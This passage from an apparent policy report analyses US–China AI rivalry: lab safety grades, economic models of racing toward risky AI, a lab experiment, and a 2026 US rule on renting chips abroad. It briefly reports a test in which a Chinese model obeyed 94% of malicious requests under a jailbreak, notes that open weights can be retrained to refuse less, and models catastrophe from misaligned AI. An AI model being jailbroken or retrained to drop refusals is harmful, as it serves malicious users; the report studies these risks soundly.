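How much an American slowdown would help also depends on how careful Chinese developers are. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their plans for preventing extreme harm from future AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists scores of zero for both Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek. The American companies also did badly. Anthropic scored best with 1.0, a D, followed by Google DeepMind with 0.77, OpenAI with 0.67, Meta with 0.33 and xAI with 0.23.

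These grades are old, and they measure plans and disclosures more than the behaviour of models. The institute also noted that Chinese companies face more government rules and have less of a tradition of publishing voluntary policies. A company may do safety work that foreigners can't see. DeepSeek published some safety tests in its 2025 paper on R1 and rated the model about as safe as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

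Direct tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI may not be neutral, but its choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

OpenAI's framework lists three ways to stop malicious users: a model that refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitoring that catches people who misuse it, and limits on who gets access. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download gives up monitoring and access limits, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. American open-weight models have the same problem, but the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

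It's hard to say how much of this is due to rivalry. Open weights help Chinese companies win foreign users, so competition gives them a reason to accept the risk. But a company may have received a low grade for planning because it doesn't expect to build dangerous AI soon, or because it discusses the subject only with its own government.

### Rivalry at home and abroad

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. All 17 changes of leader were therefore between American companies or within one of them. A company could have delayed any of these models by several weeks and still led its Chinese competitors, but not without risking its lead over other American companies.

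Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. This suggests that, at least at the frontier, American companies have influenced one another's release dates more than Chinese companies have. In the cheaper part of the market, Chinese competition led American companies to cut prices, but there is little evidence that it made them shorten their safety tests.

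China may matter more in decisions about the law. If all the American companies agreed to slow down, they would put much less pressure on one another, but politicians could still reject a slowdown by pointing to China. OpenAI's rival clause also covers rivals in any country, so a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards could give OpenAI grounds to weaken its own.

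## What race models and an experiment say about safety, 2026

Nobody can observe how long OpenAI or Anthropic would have tested their models in 2026 without competition, but economists can model the effects of racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three laboratories that race one another through takeoff with the same three under a common rule on how much research they do. In the model, the racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Both results depend on assumptions about AI that nobody can yet check, so how the model reaches them matters more than the numbers.

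### How delay reduces danger in Gan's model

Each laboratory divides its compute between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. During takeoff, capability *F* rises from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

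*K* is the laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the square root, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. *φ*(*F*) measures how much the AI helps with research and is ten times higher at the end of takeoff than at the start. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

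Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might happen:

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × d*F*/d*t*) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running a model as capable as the present one. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, so it grows with the speed of progress. In the baseline, a year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to *S* and cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

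Delay therefore lets a laboratory reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also keeps the laboratory at that level for more months, exposed to whatever danger remains. In Gan's baseline, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone.

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the future profits of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving early helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time.

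If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75% chance means *H* is about 1.39. Whether another month of delay is worthwhile then depends on who is deciding.

1. Under a common rule, all three laboratories wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. Waiting only postpones profits, which costs 0.25% a month. It is worthwhile if it lowers *H* by more than 0.0025.
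2. A laboratory that waits alone also loses some of its chance of winning. This raises the cost to 2.75% of its expected payoff.
3. Its own systems create only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone removes only a third as much danger as waiting together. A racing laboratory will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower *H* by about 0.083, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

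### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 | 53% |
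| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Even with a research share of 0.06%, the laboratories finish because their stock of chips keeps growing. After 69 months of doubling every six months, each has about 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so 0.06% of the total is over three times what a racing laboratory used for research in its first month. The result assumes that investors would keep buying chips at this pace for almost six years while the models run on them hardly improved. The 12-month limit in the table's other row is closer to what a government might try, and its benefit is much smaller.

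Gan also reworked the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8% and allows a research share of 0.72%. Takeoff would take about 48 months by the model's formula for arrival dates. Racing is still much faster, but the rule prevents 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

The lower figure also changes the explanation for the race. Competing laboratories go too fast because each wants the prize and ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. At 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after each laboratory has been made to count all the danger from its own research closes only 39%, because the two causes magnify each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap at the higher level of danger and 44% at the lower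 one. Competition for the prize is therefore the main cause of the extra risk only if AI is very dangerous.

### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. So does the 40% chance of catastrophe that would remain under strict safety reviews. Gan used that figure to work out how much safety research achieves. All four figures are judgements. The 25% is an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

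The 50% research share is also an assumption. Gan chose it first, then adjusted how much a head start helps in winning the prize until the model's laboratories would choose 50% themselves. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for laboratories to race this hard, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

No level of competition produces the 50% share when takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. The same is true when a year's pause for safety work would leave the risk above about 49%, or when more than about 79% of the danger comes from running models rather than from training stronger ones.

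The first two limits are close to real forecasts. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this takeoff range from 9 to 18 months. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and assuming one would probably raise them. Past these limits, the laboratories still race, often harder. With a 12-month takeoff and the same competition for the prize, they put 95% of their compute into research, finish in under ten months and face a 79% chance of catastrophe.

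### One laboratory's restraint and the White House Accord

If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose, they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the first laboratory cuts its share only to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%.

The rivals might not have slowed at all. When the laboratories are nearly equal, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory is worth without it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. Otherwise they speed up. For three laboratories the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio in the baseline, and for four it is 8. For two it is 0, so the other always slows down a little. If the same reasoning applied to countries, restraint would work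 better between two countries than among many companies, but Gan models only domestic laboratories.

In this model, the White House Accord doesn't change the race. It requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so every laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. Audits can still lead to more safety work. If every laboratory spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which would limit the drop. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4%.

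The model probably overstates this response. To raise research to 75%, the laboratories stop serving customers entirely, which costs them nothing because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. Real companies need that revenue to buy chips. In the model, a laboratory also gains by breaking any voluntary promise to go slower, but Anthropic postponed its next training run in November although no rule required it to. That six-week delay suggests that companies care about things the model leaves out, but one delay doesn't refute the prediction about the Accord.

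### Why full openness slows the race

If these laboratories immediately published every discovery about capabilities, their total research would slow to the same level as under the common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and add to a danger they all share. Each would therefore face the same balance between the benefit of speed and the danger as the whole industry does.

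Real open-weight models are far from this. A developer usually publishes a model some time after making the discoveries behind it, and in Gan's baseline even a three-month head start improves a developer's odds against each rival by about 25%. Companies also keep some research private. Publication in 2026 was also mostly one-sided, so American companies could learn from DeepSeek's papers and still have a strong incentive to race.

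As Gan points out, openness between domestic laboratories would also help foreign ones, but the model leaves out foreign laboratories. It also excludes the misuse of downloaded AI models, because its catastrophes come only from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The model therefore supports an argument about the incentive to hurry, but it gives little reason to think that releasing today's weights makes the world safer.

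### When a leader gains by waiting

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, whereas real companies can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stopped could not start again.

A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1, and each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at the rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the rate *β* with its rival's. The firms care about a disaster only because they would lose these profits.

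What they do depends on the hazard of racing, *λ*.

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), keeping to the threshold forever is not stable, because either firm gains by racing.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, unconditional racing is no longer stable but restraint is.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. A more dangerous technology can therefore produce more careful firms. Between them, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it by slowing down if the other is determined to race. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

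In this equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind always races until it catches up. The leader may slow down and let it, because both will keep to the safety threshold once they are level. Cooperation therefore begins when the follower catches up, which is what critics of an American slowdown fear China would do. The important question is whether the follower then stops racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms.

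A small lead makes the leader more willing to wait. In one of their examples, with the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard equivalent to 0.9, the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 units ahead, and it lets the follower catch up. By their formulas, slowing down at once is better for the leader than racing forever only if its lead is less than about 0.29 units. With a longer lead, it would have to give up its advantage gradually for too long before cooperation started. (A unit is the distance a firm covers at top speed in one unit of time, and the model doesn't say how many months that is.)

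This result is the opposite of the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams choose a level of safety only once. Here, a close rival can respond in kind when the other side holds back or races.

This works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9 and the other values stay the same. On their scale, permanent restraint is worth 0.40 to a firm. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.34 if the rival reacts at once, but about 0.42 if the rival never notices. With these values, restraint is stable only if firms can hide their progress for less than about 0.6 units of time. If the hazard is high enough, restraint is stable no matter how long they can hide it.

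Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI models would shorten this period, so the race model supports the arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Its result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. In this model, a firm can also use information to detect that its rival has broken an agreement, which gives both firms a reason to keep it.

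Developing AI costs nothing in this model, so cheaper training could matter only by speeding up progress. If better methods doubled the firms' top speed but did not speed up safety research, the limits in the example would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3. A hazard of 0.9 would then be too low to sustain restraint. If safety research also doubled in speed, the limits would fall only to 1 and 2, and the firms would still race. Firms lose more by waiting when growth is faster, so safety research would have to speed up by more than capabilities to offset that loss.

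### More competitors and cheaper compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which money and chips are the main constraint. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. If more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it.

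When enough firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2, and otherwise the winner gains 1. Building it is worth −0.2 to a firm with no rivals, so that firm would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.8, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −0.5. Joining is then the better choice, as long as it doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely.

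In this model, cheaper AI always brings AGI sooner because it gives each firm more to spend in real terms. With few competitors, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they make it less safe. Lower costs could therefore reduce safety if they also let enough new companies reach the frontier to pass that number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, they may slow down a little, keep the same pace or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. Both models require a commitment that rivals believe, which is difficult to make when a company can change its own rules.

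The most direct treatment of falling costs is older. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each player buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

*s* = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

The chance that a player causes no disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*). *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly each improves with more compute. (These are not the *α* and *β* of the previous model.) The key number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

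If a player doubles both kinds of compute, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and *s* starts at 4, which means an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling both kinds of compute raises that chance to about 83% if *θ* is 0.5, but lowers it to about 77% if *θ* is 1.5. This reasoning leads to the paper's main result, that for identical players cheaper compute makes AI safer when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous when *θ* is above it.

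*θ* may be low, or even negative, if customers won't buy an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars. It may be high if more capable systems are much harder to control. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless behaviour improved at similar rates as language models got larger. This is mild evidence that *θ* was low for the chatbots of the time, but we can infer little from it about AI that does its own research.

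Cheaper chips and better training methods can affect safety differently. Chips can be used for either safety or performance research, but a better training method may raise only *B*, the productivity of performance research. If *θ* is 1 and spending doesn't change, doubling *B* halves *s*. DeepSeek's methods could also help safety researchers, because a strong model that is cheap to run lowers the cost of their experiments, but the methods may not help both kinds of research equally.

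Whether a close race is dangerous also depends on *θ*. When *θ* is high, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the weaker player catch up leads both to cut corners, so a subsidy does more good, or less harm, if it goes to the stronger one. When *θ* is low and either player could cause a disaster, helping the weaker player is better. A very large subsidy to one player makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to be careful. But a small subsidy can do harm, so a policy that would work if it created an overwhelming lead may backfire if it creates a modest one.

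Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and did not prove them. They also assume that the prize for winning has a fixed size. A player that wanted better AI for its own sake might keep racing even after its rivals had given up.

### What a narrower gap and lower costs imply

| Model | If the gap narrows | If AI gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
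| Gan | The laboratories start level, but one more at the frontier makes the race faster | Faster if more laboratories reach the frontier, slower if the prize shrinks |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader is more willing to slow down | Faster unless safety research speeds up by even more |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms put more of their resources into speed | Safer with few firms, more dangerous with many |
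| Jensen and colleagues | More dangerous if *θ* is high, possibly safer if it is low | More dangerous if *θ* is above *α*/*β*, safer if it is below |

The entries for Gan extend the model to cheaper AI, which it doesn't cover directly. Cheap training could add a fourth laboratory to the race, but low-cost rivals could make it easier for customers to switch, so that arriving first matters less. If a head start counts for half as much, three laboratories spend 8% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. With both changes, waiting becomes worthwhile once *H* falls by about 0.058, well below the 0.083 needed in the baseline. The smaller advantage from a head start would then slow the race more than the fourth laboratory would speed it up.

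The models disagree mostly because they give developers different ways to respond. Developers have a reason to cooperate with a close rival if they can watch each other and react, but not if they choose only once. The models also differ on what makes AI safer. In Gan's model, safety depends mainly on time, so anything that speeds up the race is dangerous. In the other two models with resource choices, safety depends on spending, so a richer or better-equipped firm may be safer even if it is faster.

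Race models in which rivals can react to each other seem more realistic for the US–China contest than those with a single irreversible choice, because both countries make new decisions with every generation of AI models. But restraint also depends on seeing what the other side is doing, and neither government has reliable knowledge of the other's unreleased models. Inspections would make a narrow gap less dangerous.

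### An experiment with an invented race

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an online game. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They also earned the following amounts in an experimental currency.

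| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine. The player with more steps at the end won 100, and players who tied split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

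These rules make a single unsafe move very tempting. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, so that player's expected payoff is about 99. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for the two hypotheses they had registered in advance. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the game, didn't predict how often they played Unsafe. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10% to test a prediction that behaviour would differ more at low risk. In the main regressions, the 60% and 90% groups played Unsafe somewhat less than the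 10% group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people copied their rivals. If both players had been level and playing safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe next by 80% to 90%. Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This result held in every version of the analysis that tested for it.

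The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each participant's first move, and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Falling behind may encourage people to take risks, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

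Because the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, a new experiment should check them. They also warn that the regressions don't prove cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything earlier in the game. Their simple model of evolving strategies reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when the players behave almost at random, so it adds little support.

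### What carries over to companies and governments

The experiment differs most from the race models in who bears the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken chances, much as a faulty product brings lawsuits against the company that made it. A catastrophe could also ruin that company's rivals. Sharing the risk could change behaviour in either direction. People might take more chances if others bore part of the harm, or if staying safe no longer protected them from a reckless rival. They might also be more careful if they knew their rival had as much to lose.

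The participants also saw every move their rival made. An AI company can see when a competitor releases a model, but often can't tell whether it skipped a test. Companies may still copy behaviour they can see. OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards formalises the same response, but with conditions that the participants didn't have. Companies also have lawyers, boards and months to decide, which may make them less impulsive but could make a decision to match a rival harder to reverse.

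The experiment is even less like the situation governments face. Its participants could only choose Safe or Unsafe, while the US and China can negotiate, carry out inspections, make threats or restrict the other side's access to chips. If governments also tend to copy what they see, they might copy restraint as easily as recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments, which would bring the game closer to the choices the two governments have.

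## New chip rules and US–China talks, autumn 2026

In September 2026 the United States agreed to a dialogue with China on AI, and in November it made renting American chips abroad much harder for Chinese companies. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two sides met in Shenzhen.

### From selling chips to restricting rentals

A year earlier, American policy had been loosening. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the details on 15 January. Officials had previously refused licences for such powerful chips by default. Now they would judge each application case by case, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume bought by American customers.

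The change covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure used since the first controls) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The 21,000 ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which officials would normally have refused a licence under the 2023 rule. In effect, the Trump administration had gone back to the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022, letting China buy good chips once American companies had better ones.

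One argument for these sales is that Chinese engineers who work on Nvidia chips write software for Nvidia rather than for Huawei. The argument against is that Chinese laboratories are short of compute, and 20,000 H200s would give them about ten times the processing power that DeepSeek used to train V3. Shipments were reportedly still "minimal" in July 2026, so neither effect had much chance to appear. American officials may have been slow to grant licences, or Beijing may have discouraged companies from buying, accepting less compute in the short term to protect its own chipmakers.

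Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips from companies in other countries. Since 2023, the United States had required a licence to sell such chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was, and Holland & Knight (2026) describes guidance on that requirement issued in the middle of 2026. But the rules didn't clearly stop a Malaysian company from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but companies had little reason to smuggle chips that they could rent out, apparently without breaking the law.

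Nvidia itself tried to limit the practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, it told data-centre operators in early November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 100,000 chips could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, enough for about 24 clusters the size of the one that trained V3.

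### What the November rule requires

The Commerce Department announced its own rule on 15 November and released the text the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to deny companies from countries of concern the use of American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI in general, and the rule covers ordinary language models as well as more capable ones. The Bureau's reasons, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, are similar to those it gave in 2023.

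The main requirements are as follows.

| What the supplier does | When it needs a licence | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country | If the centre gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP | Chips used only for commercial recommender systems |
| Sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | For any use | Recipients with an American headquarters or parent |
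| Sends advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | For any use | Deals involving only preapproved companies |
| Makes or packages certain advanced chips for another company | If the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" | None comparable |

The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule treats Macau the same way. Officials chose the five named countries because they saw a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there would pass chips on. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those five countries without a licence, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

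A recommender system chooses which products or videos to show a user. The exemption could matter a great deal to Chinese shopping and social media companies with customers abroad. But the same chips can also train language models, so the rule requires that the system only make recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

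Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that data centres count together if a network lets them work as a single pool. The limit also covers indirect access, so if a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, those chips count too.

The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the centre refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. This is probably the rule's most effective provision, because an operator that wants more chips from Nvidia has to disclose its customers. A data centre that has already bought its chips can also become subject to the rule by taking on more Chinese customers.

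The rule took effect without prior consultation, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rented large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same document formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. This removed the limits on how many chips most countries could buy and the licence requirement for exporting the weights of very large closed models. The United States now controls the rental of 1,000 chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company, but has no comparable rule on exporting the weights of a model trained on 100,000 chips in Texas.

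### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a total TPP of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of about 750, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. VOA's count is consistent with the H100 figures if each newer chip has a TPP of about 36,000.

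DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. That cluster had a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the new limit. A Chinese company that stayed just below the limit could still train V3, but it would take about five months instead of two. The next table extends the calculation to other models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and assuming the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

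| Model | Training compute (operations) | Time on 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 8 years |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 60 years |

WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But that exemption covered chip purchases, while the new limit covers rentals to customers whom the United States already bars from buying the chips. For such a customer, 760 chips is quite a lot for experiments but very little for training a frontier model. OpenAI had access to more than 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025.

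A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the frontier over time, because American companies keep adding chips while their Chinese rivals can't rent more without permission. But better algorithms loosen the limit by letting a renter do more with the same 12 million TPP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, matching GPT-5 on the permitted chips would take eight years with the methods of August 2025 but 11 months with those of August 2027.

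Whether the limit is low enough depends on what the United States wants from it. A fixed limit may help keep Chinese developers well behind American ones for years, but it can only delay China in getting a particular dangerous capability, such as writing attacks on web browsers. Delay was less useful by November 2026, because GLM-5.3 could already build such attacks and anyone could download it.

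### Whether compute still limits China

The rule makes sense only if a shortage of chips still holds Chinese developers back. The evidence suggests that it does, but by less than one might expect from the difference in chips. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, a developer that loses half its compute falls about three months further behind. Losing a quarter sets it back a little over one month, and losing three-quarters sets it back about six.

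Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their compute was rented abroad. A loss of about half would be enough to turn a six-month lag into the nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware warned of in November. That is a large effect in a close race, but it would not put China out of it. The lag would keep growing if Chinese companies then added chips more slowly than American ones.

The effect on serving customers is probably larger. A company with half as many chips can answer roughly half as many requests, whatever the growth rate. But the rule doesn't appear to stop foreign businesses from running open-weight Chinese models on their own chips, so it could hurt Moonshot's revenue without much reducing the use of its models.

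John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in a statement quoted by VOA, saying it showed China's Communist Party that America was serious about closing loopholes China had exploited for years. The rule should work best on large clusters, which are hard to hide from the companies that supply and maintain them. Governments in the region also have reasons to help. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

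Small rentals will be harder to control. A Chinese company could apparently rent up to 760 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, because the sites would have to work together and would then count as linked. But it could use each site to run a separate experiment or serve users in a different country. It could also generate practice answers for reinforcement learning at separate sites, although sending updated weights to those sites might count as linking them.

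### Too late, or good for Huawei?

Chinese companies had three years to rent the chips that the United States had banned them from buying, which is the strongest reason to think the rule comes too late. They used some of that time to train models whose weights are now public. The 90-day transition gives them a little longer. A company renting 10,000 H100s could use 21.6 million chip-hours in that period, enough to repeat all of V3's training almost eight times.

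However, newer models quickly overtake existing ones. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index in two months, so a company that can't train successors soon loses most of the benefit of its old chips. The delay reduced the rule's effect on 2026 models much more than on 2028 models.

Another objection is that the rule will speed up Chinese chipmaking, because companies that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia will buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better designs and software. CSET expected something similar from the 2023 controls. The argument is plausible in the long run, particularly for software, because companies that already have programs written for Huawei's chips can more easily buy more of them.

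In the short run, Huawei's chip output depends more on its manufacturing capacity than on demand. Epoch AI expects that output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Even if Nvidia stopped growing, Huawei would have to double its output every year for more than four and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of foreign memory chips could cut Huawei's output to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If that happened and Nvidia doubled its output in both 2027 and 2028, Huawei's output would hardly grow.

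China can stay in the race without matching Nvidia. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and domestic chips alone, which come from Huawei and other Chinese companies, might keep them at a few per cent. On these numbers, Chinese developers would neither collapse nor catch up in compute, and they would depend on efficient methods even more than they do now.

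The November rule is also meant to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories to get around the limits of Chinese ones. A foreign factory has to presume that certain advanced chips need a licence unless it can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to show it. This closes off one way to turn extra money into extra chips quickly, though it doesn't make Huawei's domestic factories any worse. The rule also affects some companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight points out that designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless the government has already approved them.

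### Doubts about the law and the motive

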